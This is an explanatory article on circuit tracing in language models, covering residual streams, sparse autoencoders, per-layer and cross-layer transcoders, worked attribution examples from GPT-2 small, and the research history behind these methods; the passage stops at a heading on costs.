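# Circuit tracing in language models: from the first transcoders to the open-source tools

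## What circuit tracing explains, and the parts of a language model it works on

Circuit tracing is a method for explaining how a language model arrived at a particular output. A researcher picks a prompt and the word the model gives next, swaps parts of the model for more readable substitutes, and draws a graph of the steps that lead from the prompt to that word. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that studies the mechanisms inside trained neural networks. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that developers design only the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

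A model given the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" could answer "Austin" because training left it with a direct association between Dallas and Austin, or because it computes "Texas" first and then the capital of Texas. The output is the same either way, so it can't show which explanation is correct. A 2025 survey of circuit research by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describes a trace of this prompt in Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model whose parameters are public. Units associated with Texas became active first, followed by units that promote the word "Austin". The trace also contained direct paths from Dallas to Austin, so both explanations were partly correct.

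A graph of this kind covers one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues liken it to the execution trace of a program. The graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's vector into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

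Circuit tracing still relies on the description of this stack in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each layer computes something from the vector that reaches it and adds the result to that vector instead of overwriting it. The vector at any depth is therefore the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. Researchers say that a layer "reads" from the stream and "writes" to it, meaning that the layer multiplies the stream by one matrix to get its input and multiplies its result by another matrix before adding it to the stream.

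The useful consequence is that the stream itself is linear. What layer 3 wrote is still there as a separate term in the sum at layer 20, unless some layer in between has cancelled it. A researcher can therefore multiply the output weights of layer 3 by the input weights of layer 20 and get the strength of the direct connection between them. (There is a complication: a normalisation step rescales the vector before each layer. Circuit tracing deals with it by holding the scale fixed.)

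A transformer with no layers could predict the next token only from the current one. It could learn, for example, that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Two kinds of layer, which alternate through the model, allow more complex predictions.

Attention layers move information between token positions. Each one contains several heads that operate in parallel, and the output of a head at position i is

W_O W_V · (A_i1 x_1 + A_i2 x_2 + … + A_ii x_i)

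Here x_j is the residual stream at position j, and A_ij is the weight the head gives to position j when computing its output at position i. The weights for each position i add up to one. Two other matrices, W_Q and W_K, determine them by scoring every pair of positions. A head thus has two halves that researchers can study separately. The QK half determines which earlier tokens the head reads from, and the OV half determines what it copies from them. In the Dallas prompt, the QK half might make a head at the final "in" put most of its weight on "Dallas". The OV half then determines whether the head copies the fact that Dallas is a city or the fact that it is in Texas.

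The OV half is easier to trace than the QK half because everything it does is linear, like the stream, once the attention weights A are fixed. The QK half is nonlinear. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the Anthropic paper that gave the method its name, takes the attention weights from the real run as given. Its graphs therefore show what information flows from one position to another, but they don't explain why the model moved it.

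MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time. An MLP layer multiplies the stream by a matrix to get an input value for each of its neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each value, and multiplies the results by a second matrix to get the output it writes back to the stream. The simplest such function, ReLU, turns negative values into zero and leaves positive values unchanged. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. In GPT-2 small, for example, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons and the stream has 768 dimensions.

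The 2021 framework mostly left out MLP layers. Elhage and colleagues studied small attention-only models, reported much less success in understanding MLP layers, and called the omission a major weakness. Circuit tracing grew out of attempts to fix this weakness.

### Circuits, and why neurons make poor parts for them

The term "circuit" comes from research on image models. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), written at OpenAI, defined a circuit as a subgraph of a neural network, made up of features and the weighted connections between them. The researchers studied InceptionV1, an image classifier, and could see how it recognized a car from its wheels and windows, or a curve from shorter curves and lines. A feature in that network was often a single neuron, and they could work out the algorithm from the weights.

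A neuron often responds to a single kind of thing, but not always. One InceptionV1 neuron responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic, and they make weights hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues note that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

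Neurons that respond to only one kind of input are even rarer in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a very small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The usual explanation is superposition, the storage of more features than the network has dimensions to hold them. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, 25 MLP layers have written to the residual stream, each with four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The neurons therefore outnumber the dimensions a hundred to one, which suggests that something like superposition is happening. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed the effect in a tiny network trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were active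 much of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. When each feature was active only rarely, the network stored extra ones at overlapping angles. Overlap causes interference, since one active feature looks like a faint trace of its neighbours. But rarely active features seldom occur together, and a ReLU can filter out small amounts of noise. It is less certain how far this carries over to large models, as the paper acknowledges.

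Bricken and colleagues tried to train a model without superposition, but concluded that this would not prevent polysemantic neurons. In a simple example, a model has a single on-off neuron and must predict the next token in four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model is certain in that case and has to guess among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss falls to about 0.7. Ordinary training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even when nothing is in superposition.

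So researchers take the trained model as it is and look for features afterwards. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to reconstruct the first model's activations, the values inside it on a given input, from a few active features. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the SAE approximates an activation vector x as

x ≈ b + f_1(x) d_1 + f_2(x) d_2 + …

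where each d_i is a fixed direction, one per feature, f_i(x) is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. The SAE computes every f_i(x) with one matrix multiplication and a ReLU. Its training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activity of the features, which pushes most of them to zero on any given input. Bricken and colleagues ran this on 8 billion activation vectors from a model with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with anything from 512 to 131,072 features and studied one with 4,096 in detail.

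Most of the resulting features were much easier to interpret than the neurons. Bricken and colleagues stay agnostic about whether the features are the model's own parts or a convenient description of it. They also looked for a single, easily measured number to judge whether an SAE was working, but found none that satisfied them.

### Why SAE features alone do not give a circuit

If a circuit is a set of features and the connections between them, SAEs supply the features. The connections are still missing.

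Suppose one SAE, trained on the inputs to an MLP layer of GPT-2 small, has a feature for Polish surnames, and a second SAE, trained on the layer's outputs, has a feature that promotes words related to Poland. The strength of the connection between these two features depends on what else is in the residual stream. The surname feature is a direction in the stream that can slightly shift the inputs of all 3,072 neurons, and each neuron adds that shift to its input from the rest of the stream before applying its nonlinear function.

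In a simplified example, one of these neurons uses ReLU, and the surname feature adds 1 to its input. On a prompt where the rest of the stream contributes −2, the total is −1 and the neuron outputs zero, as it would without the surname. On a prompt where the rest contributes 3, the surname raises the output from 3 to 4. The same feature with the same weight therefore has no effect on the first prompt and an effect of 1 on the second. The arrow between the two SAE features is a sum over thousands of such neurons.

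A researcher can keep all those neurons in the circuit, which makes it far too large to read, or measure the overall effect of the surname feature on one prompt. The measurement may well be right for that prompt, but it combines the effect of the model's fixed weights with the effect of whatever else is in the prompt, so it may not hold for another. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), by Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda, opens with this dilemma. Their solution was the transcoder, a wide, sparse network trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so that readable features replace the neurons.

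### The people and the order of events

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda did that work in MATS, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme. MATS describes itself as an independent research and educational programme. Its fellows spend twelve weeks working with a mentor, mostly in Berkeley or London. The MATS page for the transcoder paper lists Dunefsky and Chlenski as fellows. Nanda, of Google DeepMind, was their mentor.

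MATS is only loosely an "outside" programme. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* lists mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Goodfire, among other places. Nanda also co-wrote Anthropic's 2021 framework, and the transcoder paper credits Joshua Batson of Anthropic with inspiring the work.

The interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, produced the 2025 tracing method and much of the theory above. Members of Anthropic's Fellows programme, in which outside researchers work on projects with Anthropic mentors, wrote the open library for circuit tracing. The library's first release used transcoders from Gemma Scope, a collection that Google DeepMind trained for its Gemma models. Decode Research runs Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can generate a graph without setting up their own computing. EleutherAI, a non-profit that does open research on language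 models, wrote a separate library called Attribute. Goodfire, an interpretability company, built its own version of the method internally and tried it on GPT-2. OpenMOSS, a research group at Fudan University in Shanghai, works on sparse replacements for attention layers.

The idea of a transcoder is older than the MATS project. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) credits Li and colleagues in 2023 and Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic in 2024 with proposing it, and Dunefsky and colleagues with the first rigorous evaluation.

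- January 2024: Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports early experiments with sparse networks that predict an MLP layer's output from its input, and notes that they make circuit analysis much easier.
- April 2024: Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders enable fine-grained interpretable circuit analysis for language models*, present their method in an online post.
- June 2024: the same three publish the full transcoder paper.
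- March 2025: Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduce transcoders whose features write to several layers, along with attribution graphs, the graphs that the method draws for single prompts.
- May 2025: Anthropic Fellows release the open library, circuit-tracer, with an interface on Neuronpedia.
- Later in 2025: researchers from Anthropic, Decode Research, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind publish their joint survey of replications, by which time Neuronpedia users have generated over 7,000 graphs.
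- 2025 into 2026: Anthropic and OpenMOSS work on bringing attention into the graph.

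## Replacing one MLP layer with a transcoder

A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output instead of reproducing its own input.

In the 2024 design by Dunefsky and colleagues, each feature i has two vectors. Its encoder vector e_i determines how strongly the feature responds to an input x:

f_i(x) = ReLU(e_i · x + c_i)

The dot product e_i · x is large when x points in the feature's direction, and c_i is a learned constant. The decoder vector d_i is what the feature adds to the output, scaled by its activation. The transcoder's prediction is the sum over all features, plus a constant vector b:

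TC(x) = b + f_1(x) d_1 + f_2(x) d_2 + …

The language model itself stays unchanged while the transcoder trains on one layer's inputs and outputs. Training minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ (f_1(x) + f_2(x) + …)

The first term is the squared error of the prediction, and the second is an L1 penalty on the features' activity. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate prediction. Replacing MLP(x) with x would give the loss of an SAE.

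Like the MLP layer it imitates, a transcoder consists of a matrix, a nonlinear function and a second matrix. But it is wider, and it is trained with a penalty so that only a small fraction of its features are active on any one token. A transcoder for GPT-2 small has 24,576 features, while the MLP layer has 3,072 neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues compare an SAE to a debugger, which lets a programmer pause a program and read its variables. A transcoder is more like a tool that replaces one subroutine with a version people can read.

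### Why the connection between two features has two factors

Take a feature i in the transcoder for layer 3 and a feature j in the transcoder for layer 8, both at the same token. Feature i adds the vector f_i(x) d_i to the residual stream, where it remains as one term of the sum. At layer 8, feature j takes the dot product of its encoder vector with the whole stream. A dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the term from feature i contributes

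(f_i(x) d_i) · e_j = f_i(x) × (d_i · e_j)

The first factor is an activation, which depends on the prompt. The second is a dot product between two vectors that are fixed after training, so it is the same for every prompt.

The dot product is the same on every prompt, but feature i's contribution to feature j scales with feature i's activation. If the dot product is 0.5, an activation of 4.0 gives a contribution of 2.0, and an activation of 1.0 gives 0.5. On most prompts, feature i is inactive and contributes nothing.

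Feature i's contribution to feature j doesn't depend on anything else in the stream, which is the advantage over a pair of SAE features on either side of an MLP layer. The ReLUs are nonlinear, but they don't affect the contribution, because feature i's ReLU is applied before its activation is read and feature j's is applied only after all the contributions have been added together. Suppose feature j receives 2.0 from feature i, 1.5 from a second feature and −1.0 from a third, and its constant is −0.5. The total is 2.0, which the ReLU doesn't change, so the contributions and the constant add up exactly to the activation. If the total were negative, feature j would be off, and the sum would indicate only how far it was from switching on.

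The contribution is 2.0 only up to the rescaling by the normalisation step, which Dunefsky and colleagues hold fixed.

A researcher can compute the fixed factor for every feature in an earlier layer before running the model on any text, which gives a long ranking of the features that could activate feature j. When Dunefsky and colleagues did this for one layer-6 feature of GPT-2 small, a few layer-0 features stood out, but many others also had some connection to it. Far fewer contributed on a single prompt, because few of those layer-0 features were active. Even a large fixed factor has no effect on real text if the two features are never active together. Dunefsky tried to make the fixed connections sparse as well by penalizing them during training, but the resulting features were often polysemantic and the connections looked odd, so he paused the idea.

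*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still uses the same product, applying it to Gemma-3-4b-it, a Google model that accepts images as well as text. Each edge of the graph is the source feature's activation times a "virtual weight", which is computed from the source feature's decoder and the target feature's encoder.

### Following a path back to the tokens

A feature often responds to something that appeared earlier in the text, and that information arrives through attention heads. Dunefsky and colleagues take the attention weights from the real run and hold them constant. For each earlier position s, a head then adds A_ts W_O W_V x_s to the stream at position t, where A_ts is the attention weight. The contribution to feature j is

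A_ts × e_j · (W_O W_V x_s)

The number is the same if the transposes of the two matrices act on e_j instead of the matrices acting on x_s. This gives a new vector describing what the stream at position s would have to contain for this head to activate feature j. A researcher can use this vector like an encoder vector and check which features at position s wrote in that direction. If one of them has an activation of 4.0 and a dot product of 0.5 with the new vector, and the attention weight is 0.6, it contributes 4.0 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.2 to feature j.

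Most of this calculation is the same for every prompt, but the attention weight isn't, and the method gives no reason for its value.

Dunefsky and colleagues use a greedy search to find a whole circuit. It starts from one feature on one prompt, computes the contribution of every earlier feature and attention head, and keeps the few largest. It then repeats the calculation from each of those, keeping only the strongest paths, until the paths reach the first layer. Merging the paths gives a graph. The search is fast because it discards weak links immediately, but many weak links can add up to a strong effect. For one feature in their published examples, which fires mainly on the word "caught", the search missed some of what the model was doing.

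The features at the bottom of the graph are in the first layer, and researchers can interpret them from the weights alone. They take the dot product of a feature's encoder vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary and sort the results. Dunefsky and colleagues call this a de-embedding. For one first-layer feature of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were pieces of Polish surnames, such as "kowski" and "owicz". A de-embedding covers only the direct effect of the current token and leaves out what the first attention layer has already brought in from other positions.

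### How readable and how accurate the transcoders were

This arithmetic describes the transcoder. It helps people understand the language model only if the transcoder closely approximates the MLP layer and people can tell what its features mean.

For the second condition, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* reports a comparison on Pythia-410M, an open model from EleutherAI. The researchers shuffled together 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features. Without knowing which kind each feature was, they looked at the texts that activated it most and recorded whether they could see a pattern. They judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable. With samples of 50, the standard error of that difference is about four features, so a gap of three is reasonable evidence that transcoders are not much worse than SAEs, but no evidence that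 they are better.

An earlier, less careful check gave a similar impression. Dunefsky and colleagues examined the first 30 features that fired more than once in 10,000 tokens in a layer-8 transcoder for GPT-2 small, and found a pattern in 29. Of those, five fired on a single token regardless of context, four fired on the forms of a single verb, and 20 had more complex patterns. The check was not blind and had no SAE features for comparison.

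Accuracy is harder to judge because it trades off against sparsity. A transcoder with thousands of active features could imitate the layer very well without helping to explain it. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore trained transcoders and SAEs with several values of λ on GPT-2 small (120 million parameters), Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. They replaced the real MLP output with the output of each transcoder or SAE, measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token, and plotted that loss against L0, the average number of features active on a token. At a given sparsity, the transcoders did at least as well as the SAEs on all three models.

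I would have expected the SAEs to win, and the researchers were pleasantly surprised too.

A transcoder predicts the MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so it has to approximate the layer's computation, whereas an SAE takes the output itself and only has to compress it.

The test is not very demanding, at least on GPT-2 small. Dunefsky and colleagues found that the model lost little accuracy even when they replaced the layer's output with its average, the same vector for every token. They suspect the cause is dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages it to develop backups. If a constant vector does fairly well in place of the layer, a good score is weak evidence that a transcoder follows the layer closely.

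Replacing every MLP layer at once is a stricter test. When transcoders replaced all twelve MLP layers of GPT-2 small, the average loss rose from 3.59 to 4.23 nats, which means the probability of the correct next token fell to a little over half its earlier value (as a geometric mean). The loss was 4.06 nats when the first and last MLP layers, whose transcoders had the largest errors, were left intact. Each transcoder was a decent substitute by itself, but the errors built up when they were used together. This matters for circuits that run through many layers, because they depend on many transcoders.

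### Identifying features without seeing their examples

Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most and looking for a pattern. This shows what the feature responds to but not how the model computes it, and once researchers have seen the examples, they can easily read the same pattern into the circuit. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore set themselves a harder task, which they call a blind case study, in which they could use activations, contributions, fixed connections and de-embeddings but could not look at the text of any prompt until they had settled on a hypothesis.

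One study concerned feature 355 in layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They picked it for its place in the numbering, as the 300th feature that fired often enough to count. On one prompt the feature had an activation of 11.91 at token 37, and the greedy search returned paths from that token and from several before it:

- Token 37 contributed through two layer-0 features whose de-embeddings were semicolons.
- Token 36 contributed through a layer-0 feature for years such as 1973 and 1967.
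- Token 35 contributed through a layer-6 feature. Its strongest fixed connections came from two layer-0 features, one for Polish surnames and one for English surnames.
- Token 31 contributed through a layer-0 feature for an opening parenthesis.

A parenthesis, a surname, a year and a semicolon suggested an academic citation with more than one entry. A second prompt gave a similar pattern, with a small extra contribution from a feature for words such as "Retrieved", "Neuroscience" and "Springer". The researchers guessed that feature 355 fires on semicolons inside citations, then looked at the examples. The strongest were semicolons in citations, but weaker ones included semicolons in other parenthetical phrases, which they had not predicted.

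This example shows that the weights contain enough information to identify a feature, but it was one of the better results. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* lists nine blind studies. Five succeeded, two partly succeeded and two failed. One unsuccessful attempt, which the researchers had already published in April, involved a feature that fires on economic statistics. Nine features of a small model are too few to estimate a success rate, and the people who devised the method also made the guesses and graded them.

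The citation feature also shows the effect of accumulated errors. When the researchers replaced all the earlier MLP layers with transcoders, the feature's activation fell from about 12 to about 4.9. The feature still fired, so the circuit had found something real, but a graph made only of transcoder features cannot show where the missing activation, about 60% of the original, came from.

### The "greater-than" circuit

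Blind studies test whether the method can identify a single feature. Dunefsky and colleagues also applied it to a behaviour that Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had analysed in 2023. Given a prompt such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small puts most of its probability on two-digit endings above 37. The 2023 analysis traced this to particular attention heads and late MLP layers, but a whole MLP layer is a coarse unit for an explanation.

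Individual transcoder features in layer 10 responded to particular ranges of the starting year and raised the logits of later years. The comparison between two numbers therefore seems to come from several features that each cover part of the range, rather than from one feature that represents "greater than".

The researchers then tested how many features the behaviour needs. They ranked the layer-10 features by importance, kept only the top ones, and measured how much more probability the model gave to correct years than to incorrect ones. This score dropped when they added the 24th feature, number 5,315 in the transcoder, although adding features should generally raise it. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* attributes the drop to this feature alone.

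A feature can evidently matter a great deal to a behaviour by working against it. The practical lesson is that a circuit made from the features with the largest effects will not necessarily perform better as it grows. What the result says about GPT-2 is less clear. The real MLP layer may contain a component that works against the correct answer, with other components to offset it, or the transcoder may have divided up the layer's computation in a way that the model does not. A test that uses only the transcoder can't separate these two possibilities. (Goodfire later returned to the greater-than task with attribution graphs.)

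Dunefsky and colleagues acknowledge two main limits. A transcoder only approximates the MLP layer, so its errors may hide important parts of the computation, and their method takes attention patterns as given. Later researchers dealt with the first problem by keeping track of the errors. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the procedure now in use, which adds back whatever the transcoder misses in each MLP output as a separate term, so that the model behaves exactly as it did before on the given prompt. This restores the output but does not explain the missing part. Anthropic changed the transcoder itself, developing cross-layer transcoders whose features write to several layers.

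### A similar method from Fudan

In May 2024, three weeks after the first post by Dunefsky and colleagues, a group at Fudan University published nearly the same idea in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). They trained sparse networks to predict each MLP layer's output in GPT-2 small from its input, with a squared error and an L1 penalty. They called these networks skip SAEs, and adopted the name transcoders in a revised version. (Skip transcoders are a different, later design with an extra linear path.) The paper's first version cites neither Anthropic's January note nor the April post, which suggests that the group developed the idea independently.

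They also compared their skip SAEs with ordinary SAEs trained on MLP outputs, and found that the skip SAEs had better reconstruction and sparsity in 8 of the 12 layers. This agrees with the MATS result and comes from separately trained networks. Each network had 24,576 features and took about 20 hours to train on a single data-centre GPU, so a university group could afford to train one for every layer of GPT-2 small.

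The two groups differ more in how they find a circuit. Ge and colleagues combine transcoders for the MLP layers with SAEs for the attention outputs. With the attention pattern held constant and inactive features ignored, the remaining computation is linear for a given prompt. One backward pass through the model, the same procedure that computes gradients in training, gives the contribution of every feature to the output. Their algorithm, Hierarchical Attribution, removes weak features during this pass instead of afterwards. When it drops a feature, it also stops counting anything that affected the output only through that feature. On 20 prompts and at 30 levels of sparsity, this recovered more of the output than the standard approach did with the same number of features.

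Linearity also gives Ge and colleagues a quick way to score a circuit. The output equals the sum of the contributions from the nodes where the graph begins, so they can calculate how much of the output a reduced graph accounts for without running the model again. Ge and colleagues see this as an advantage over tests that disable parts of the model, because models often compensate for a missing part. But a score computed inside the graph can't show whether the graph describes the model accurately. The researchers also remove the reconstruction errors from the graph at the start, though they acknowledge that these errors help the model's performance.

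One feature in an early attention layer is active on text inside square brackets. On the sequence "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", an opening-bracket feature supplied 104% of this feature's activation at the first "1", and other features subtracted the excess. At the "3", after the inner bracket had closed, the opening-bracket contribution was 314%, because a closing-bracket feature was cancelling most of it. About 84% of the opening-bracket contribution passed through a single attention head.

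Another case was the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 small correctly completes with "Mary". Earlier research had identified the attention heads responsible and treated this sentence the same as the version that begins "When John and Mary". Ge and colleagues found that the model uses the same heads in both versions, but with different features. When Mary comes second, the model picks out the name that follows "and", but when she comes first, it relies on a feature that marks a name as a likely main subject. Analysing the heads alone could not have revealed this difference. Ge and colleagues warn that their circuits apply to particular inputs and may not generalise.

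Anthropic knew of the Fudan group before this paper. In March 2024 it used the Transformer Circuits Thread, the site where its interpretability team publishes, to recommend the group's earlier work on circuits in a model trained to play the board game Othello.

### Where the idea came from

Dunefsky and colleagues describe the transcoder as "proposed, but not explored" in two earlier texts, one by Li and colleagues and one by Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic. Both texts are short but contain somewhat more than a proposal.

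*Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure* (Marks and Mueller, 2023) contains the first description of a transcoder. The post was mainly a release of SAEs for a small Pythia model and the code for training them. The code also had an experimental option for training "MLP stretchers", networks with a wide, sparse hidden layer that learn to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Sam Marks credits the suggestion to Max Li, which explains why later papers cite Li. Marks and Mueller trained some MLP stretchers and thought the results "seemed decent", but they decided not to continue and published no measurements.

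The second is a note titled "Predicting Future Activations" in Anthropic's January 2024 update, by Adly Templeton, Joshua Batson, Adam Jermyn and Chris Olah. They tried three variations. The first predicted the values just after an MLP layer's nonlinear function from the values just before it, the second was the transcoder, and the third did something similar for attention. The first two gave interpretable features, but the team could not yet say whether these were better or worse than an SAE's. They also identified a benefit for circuit analysis, which is that a transcoder's input and output weights connect directly to the residual stream, and so to the layers before and after it. The two-factor split is based on this property. The team asked readers to treat the update like remarks at a lab meeting.

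The architecture was already known by the end of 2023, and Anthropic had described its main use a few months before the MATS project published anything. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda contributed the explicit attribution method, the path search, the comparison with SAEs that Anthropic had left open, and the case studies. They also released their code and transcoders. Anyone can browse the features of Dunefsky and Chlenski's GPT-2 set, *gpt2sm-tres-dc*, on Neuronpedia. They heard the name "transcoder" from other people in MATS and do not know who coined it.

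*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* thanks Batson, a co-author of the January note, for the discussion that prompted the work. According to the contribution statement in the April post, Nanda first had the idea of using transcoders to reverse-engineer features, Dunefsky worked out the mathematics, wrote the code and ran the case studies, and Chlenski trained the twelve GPT-2 transcoders. These accounts are compatible, since a conversation with Batson could well have led to Nanda's idea.

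The project can be called academic only in a loose sense. Two students outside the frontier laboratories, Dunefsky at Yale and Chlenski at Columbia, did most of the work, and *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* appeared at NeurIPS 2024, one of the main academic conferences on machine learning. But people inside those laboratories had suggested the idea and helped to direct the work. The students did it in Nanda's group in the winter 2024 MATS cohort and its extension, and Dunefsky had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports research on risks from AI and other long-term threats. Nanda, their mentor from Google DeepMind, later became a core contributor to the joint survey by Lindsey and colleagues.

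## Letting features write to later layers: Anthropic's cross-layer transcoder

Tracing a circuit through a whole model with the 2024 design takes one transcoder for every MLP layer. Researchers now call these per-layer transcoders (PLTs), because each feature writes only to the output of its own layer. When they are stacked, their errors add up and the graph fills with duplicate features. The transcoders train separately, so if several MLP layers write similar information about Copenhagen, the graph contains a separate Copenhagen feature for each of those layers. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, give this duplication as one reason graphs grow to hundreds of nodes.

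Normalisation is one likely reason that several layers write the same thing, even though the residual stream keeps whatever an earlier layer wrote. Heimersheim and Turner found that the vectors in the stream grow exponentially longer with depth in several families of models, and Ameisen and colleagues saw the same growth in 18L, their 18-layer research model. The normalisation step before each layer divides by that length, so if the stream has become eight times longer since layer 3, a vector that layer 3 wrote counts for an eighth as much as it did. Heimersheim and Turner conjectured that models make room for new information in this way. Later layers then have to write the old information again to maintain its strength.

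Another possible cause is that a model may have more layers than a computation has steps, so two neighbouring layers each do part of the same step. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) call this cross-layer superposition. A transcoder trained on either layer alone captures only part of the feature they compute together.

### Crosscoders, the forerunner

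Anthropic's preliminary crosscoder note, published in October 2024, proposes training one sparse network on many layers together. A crosscoder reads from several layers and reconstructs several layers, so a single feature can represent something that persists through the model.

Lindsey and colleagues illustrate the saving with a hypothetical five-layer example. Features 1 and 2 are present in all five layers, and the model combines them into feature 3, which is present in the last three. Separate SAEs on each layer would find 13 features (five copies each of features 1 and 2, and three of feature 3), and many arrows in the resulting graph would show only that a feature persists between layers. An ideal crosscoder would find three features, which would make the graph simple.

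They then trained a crosscoder on all layers of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, which suggests that many of the SAE features were redundant. However, at large budgets it needed about twice as much training compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

The experiment also showed that a feature's direction in the residual stream often changes from layer to layer, even while the feature remains strong. Yun and colleagues had earlier fitted a single set of directions to all layers, which treats a feature as the same only if its direction stays the same. A crosscoder gives each feature a separate decoder vector for every layer and identifies the feature by the inputs that activate it. The cross-layer transcoder also gives each feature separate decoder vectors for different layers, which is the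 main reason for its size.

A crosscoder that reads from every layer is awkward for tracing circuits, because a feature could depend on late layers and still write to early ones. Lindsey and colleagues therefore also tried causal versions, in which each feature reads from one layer and writes only to that layer and later ones. They called one version, which predicts MLP outputs instead of the residual stream, a "cross-layer transcoder", and their note describes only preliminary experiments with it. Five months later, it was the basis of Anthropic's tracing method.

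### How a cross-layer transcoder works

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has a set of features for each layer of the model. For a single token, Ameisen and colleagues define it with two equations, here in slightly simplified notation:

a_k = JumpReLU(E_k x_k)

ŷ_m = D_1→m a_1 + D_2→m a_2 + … + D_m→m a_m

In the first equation, x_k is the residual stream at layer k, E_k is the matrix of encoder vectors for that layer's features, and a_k is the list of their activations. In the second, ŷ_m is the predicted output of MLP layer m, and D_k→m is the matrix of decoder vectors that layer-k features use to write to layer m. In a three-layer model, a layer-1 feature has three decoder vectors, a layer-2 feature has two and a layer-3 feature has one. If all the decoder matrices between different layers were zero, the CLT would be a set of PLTs.

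A layer-3 feature's contribution to a layer-8 feature along the residual stream is still the layer-3 feature's activation times a fixed number. That number is now the dot product of the layer-8 feature's encoder vector with the sum of the layer-3 feature's decoder vectors for layers 3 to 7.

JumpReLU replaces the ReLU of the 2024 transcoders. It leaves a value unchanged if it is above a threshold, which training sets separately for each feature, and otherwise turns it into zero. With a threshold of 0.5, an input of 0.4 gives zero and an input of 0.9 gives 0.9. This removes weak activations without shrinking strong ones. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed JumpReLU for SAEs in 2024, and Anthropic's January 2025 update on training methods credits their work. A hard threshold is difficult to train because moving it slightly leaves the output unchanged for almost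 every input, so there is no gradient to follow. Rajamanoharan and colleagues substitute an approximate gradient for inputs close to the threshold. Anthropic does the same but lets that gradient adjust all the network's parameters, while the original method adjusted only the thresholds.

Training minimises the sum of two terms:

‖ŷ_1 − y_1‖² + ‖ŷ_2 − y_2‖² + … + ‖ŷ_L − y_L‖²

λ × the sum over all features i of tanh(c · ‖d_i‖ · a_i)

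The first term is the squared error of the prediction, summed over all L layers. In the second, a_i is the activation of feature i, and d_i is all of that feature's decoder vectors joined end to end into one vector. Multiplying a_i by the length of d_i prevents training from lowering the penalty just by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors.

Tanh rises steeply from zero and levels off at one, whereas an L1 penalty keeps growing with the activation, so training tends to make every active feature weaker than it should be. With c = 4, the value in Anthropic's January 2025 recipe, and a decoder length of 1, activations of 0.1, 0.5 and 5 receive tanh penalties of 0.38, 0.96 and practically 1. The penalty is therefore close to a count of the active features. Adam Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic described a tanh penalty for SAEs on the Transformer Circuits Thread in February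 2024.

This penalty also explains why a CLT merges repeated features into one. Suppose a feature with an activation of 1 writes to nine layers, with a decoder vector of length 1 for each. The joined vector has length 3, so the penalty is tanh(12), or almost exactly 1. If the feature wrote to only one layer, the penalty would be tanh(4), which is also almost exactly 1. Writing to eight more layers therefore adds almost nothing to the penalty, whereas using nine separate features would multiply it by nine. In the crosscoder experiments, Lindsey and colleagues had used a penalty that added up the lengths of the decoder vectors, so each extra layer did increase it.

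### What it costs

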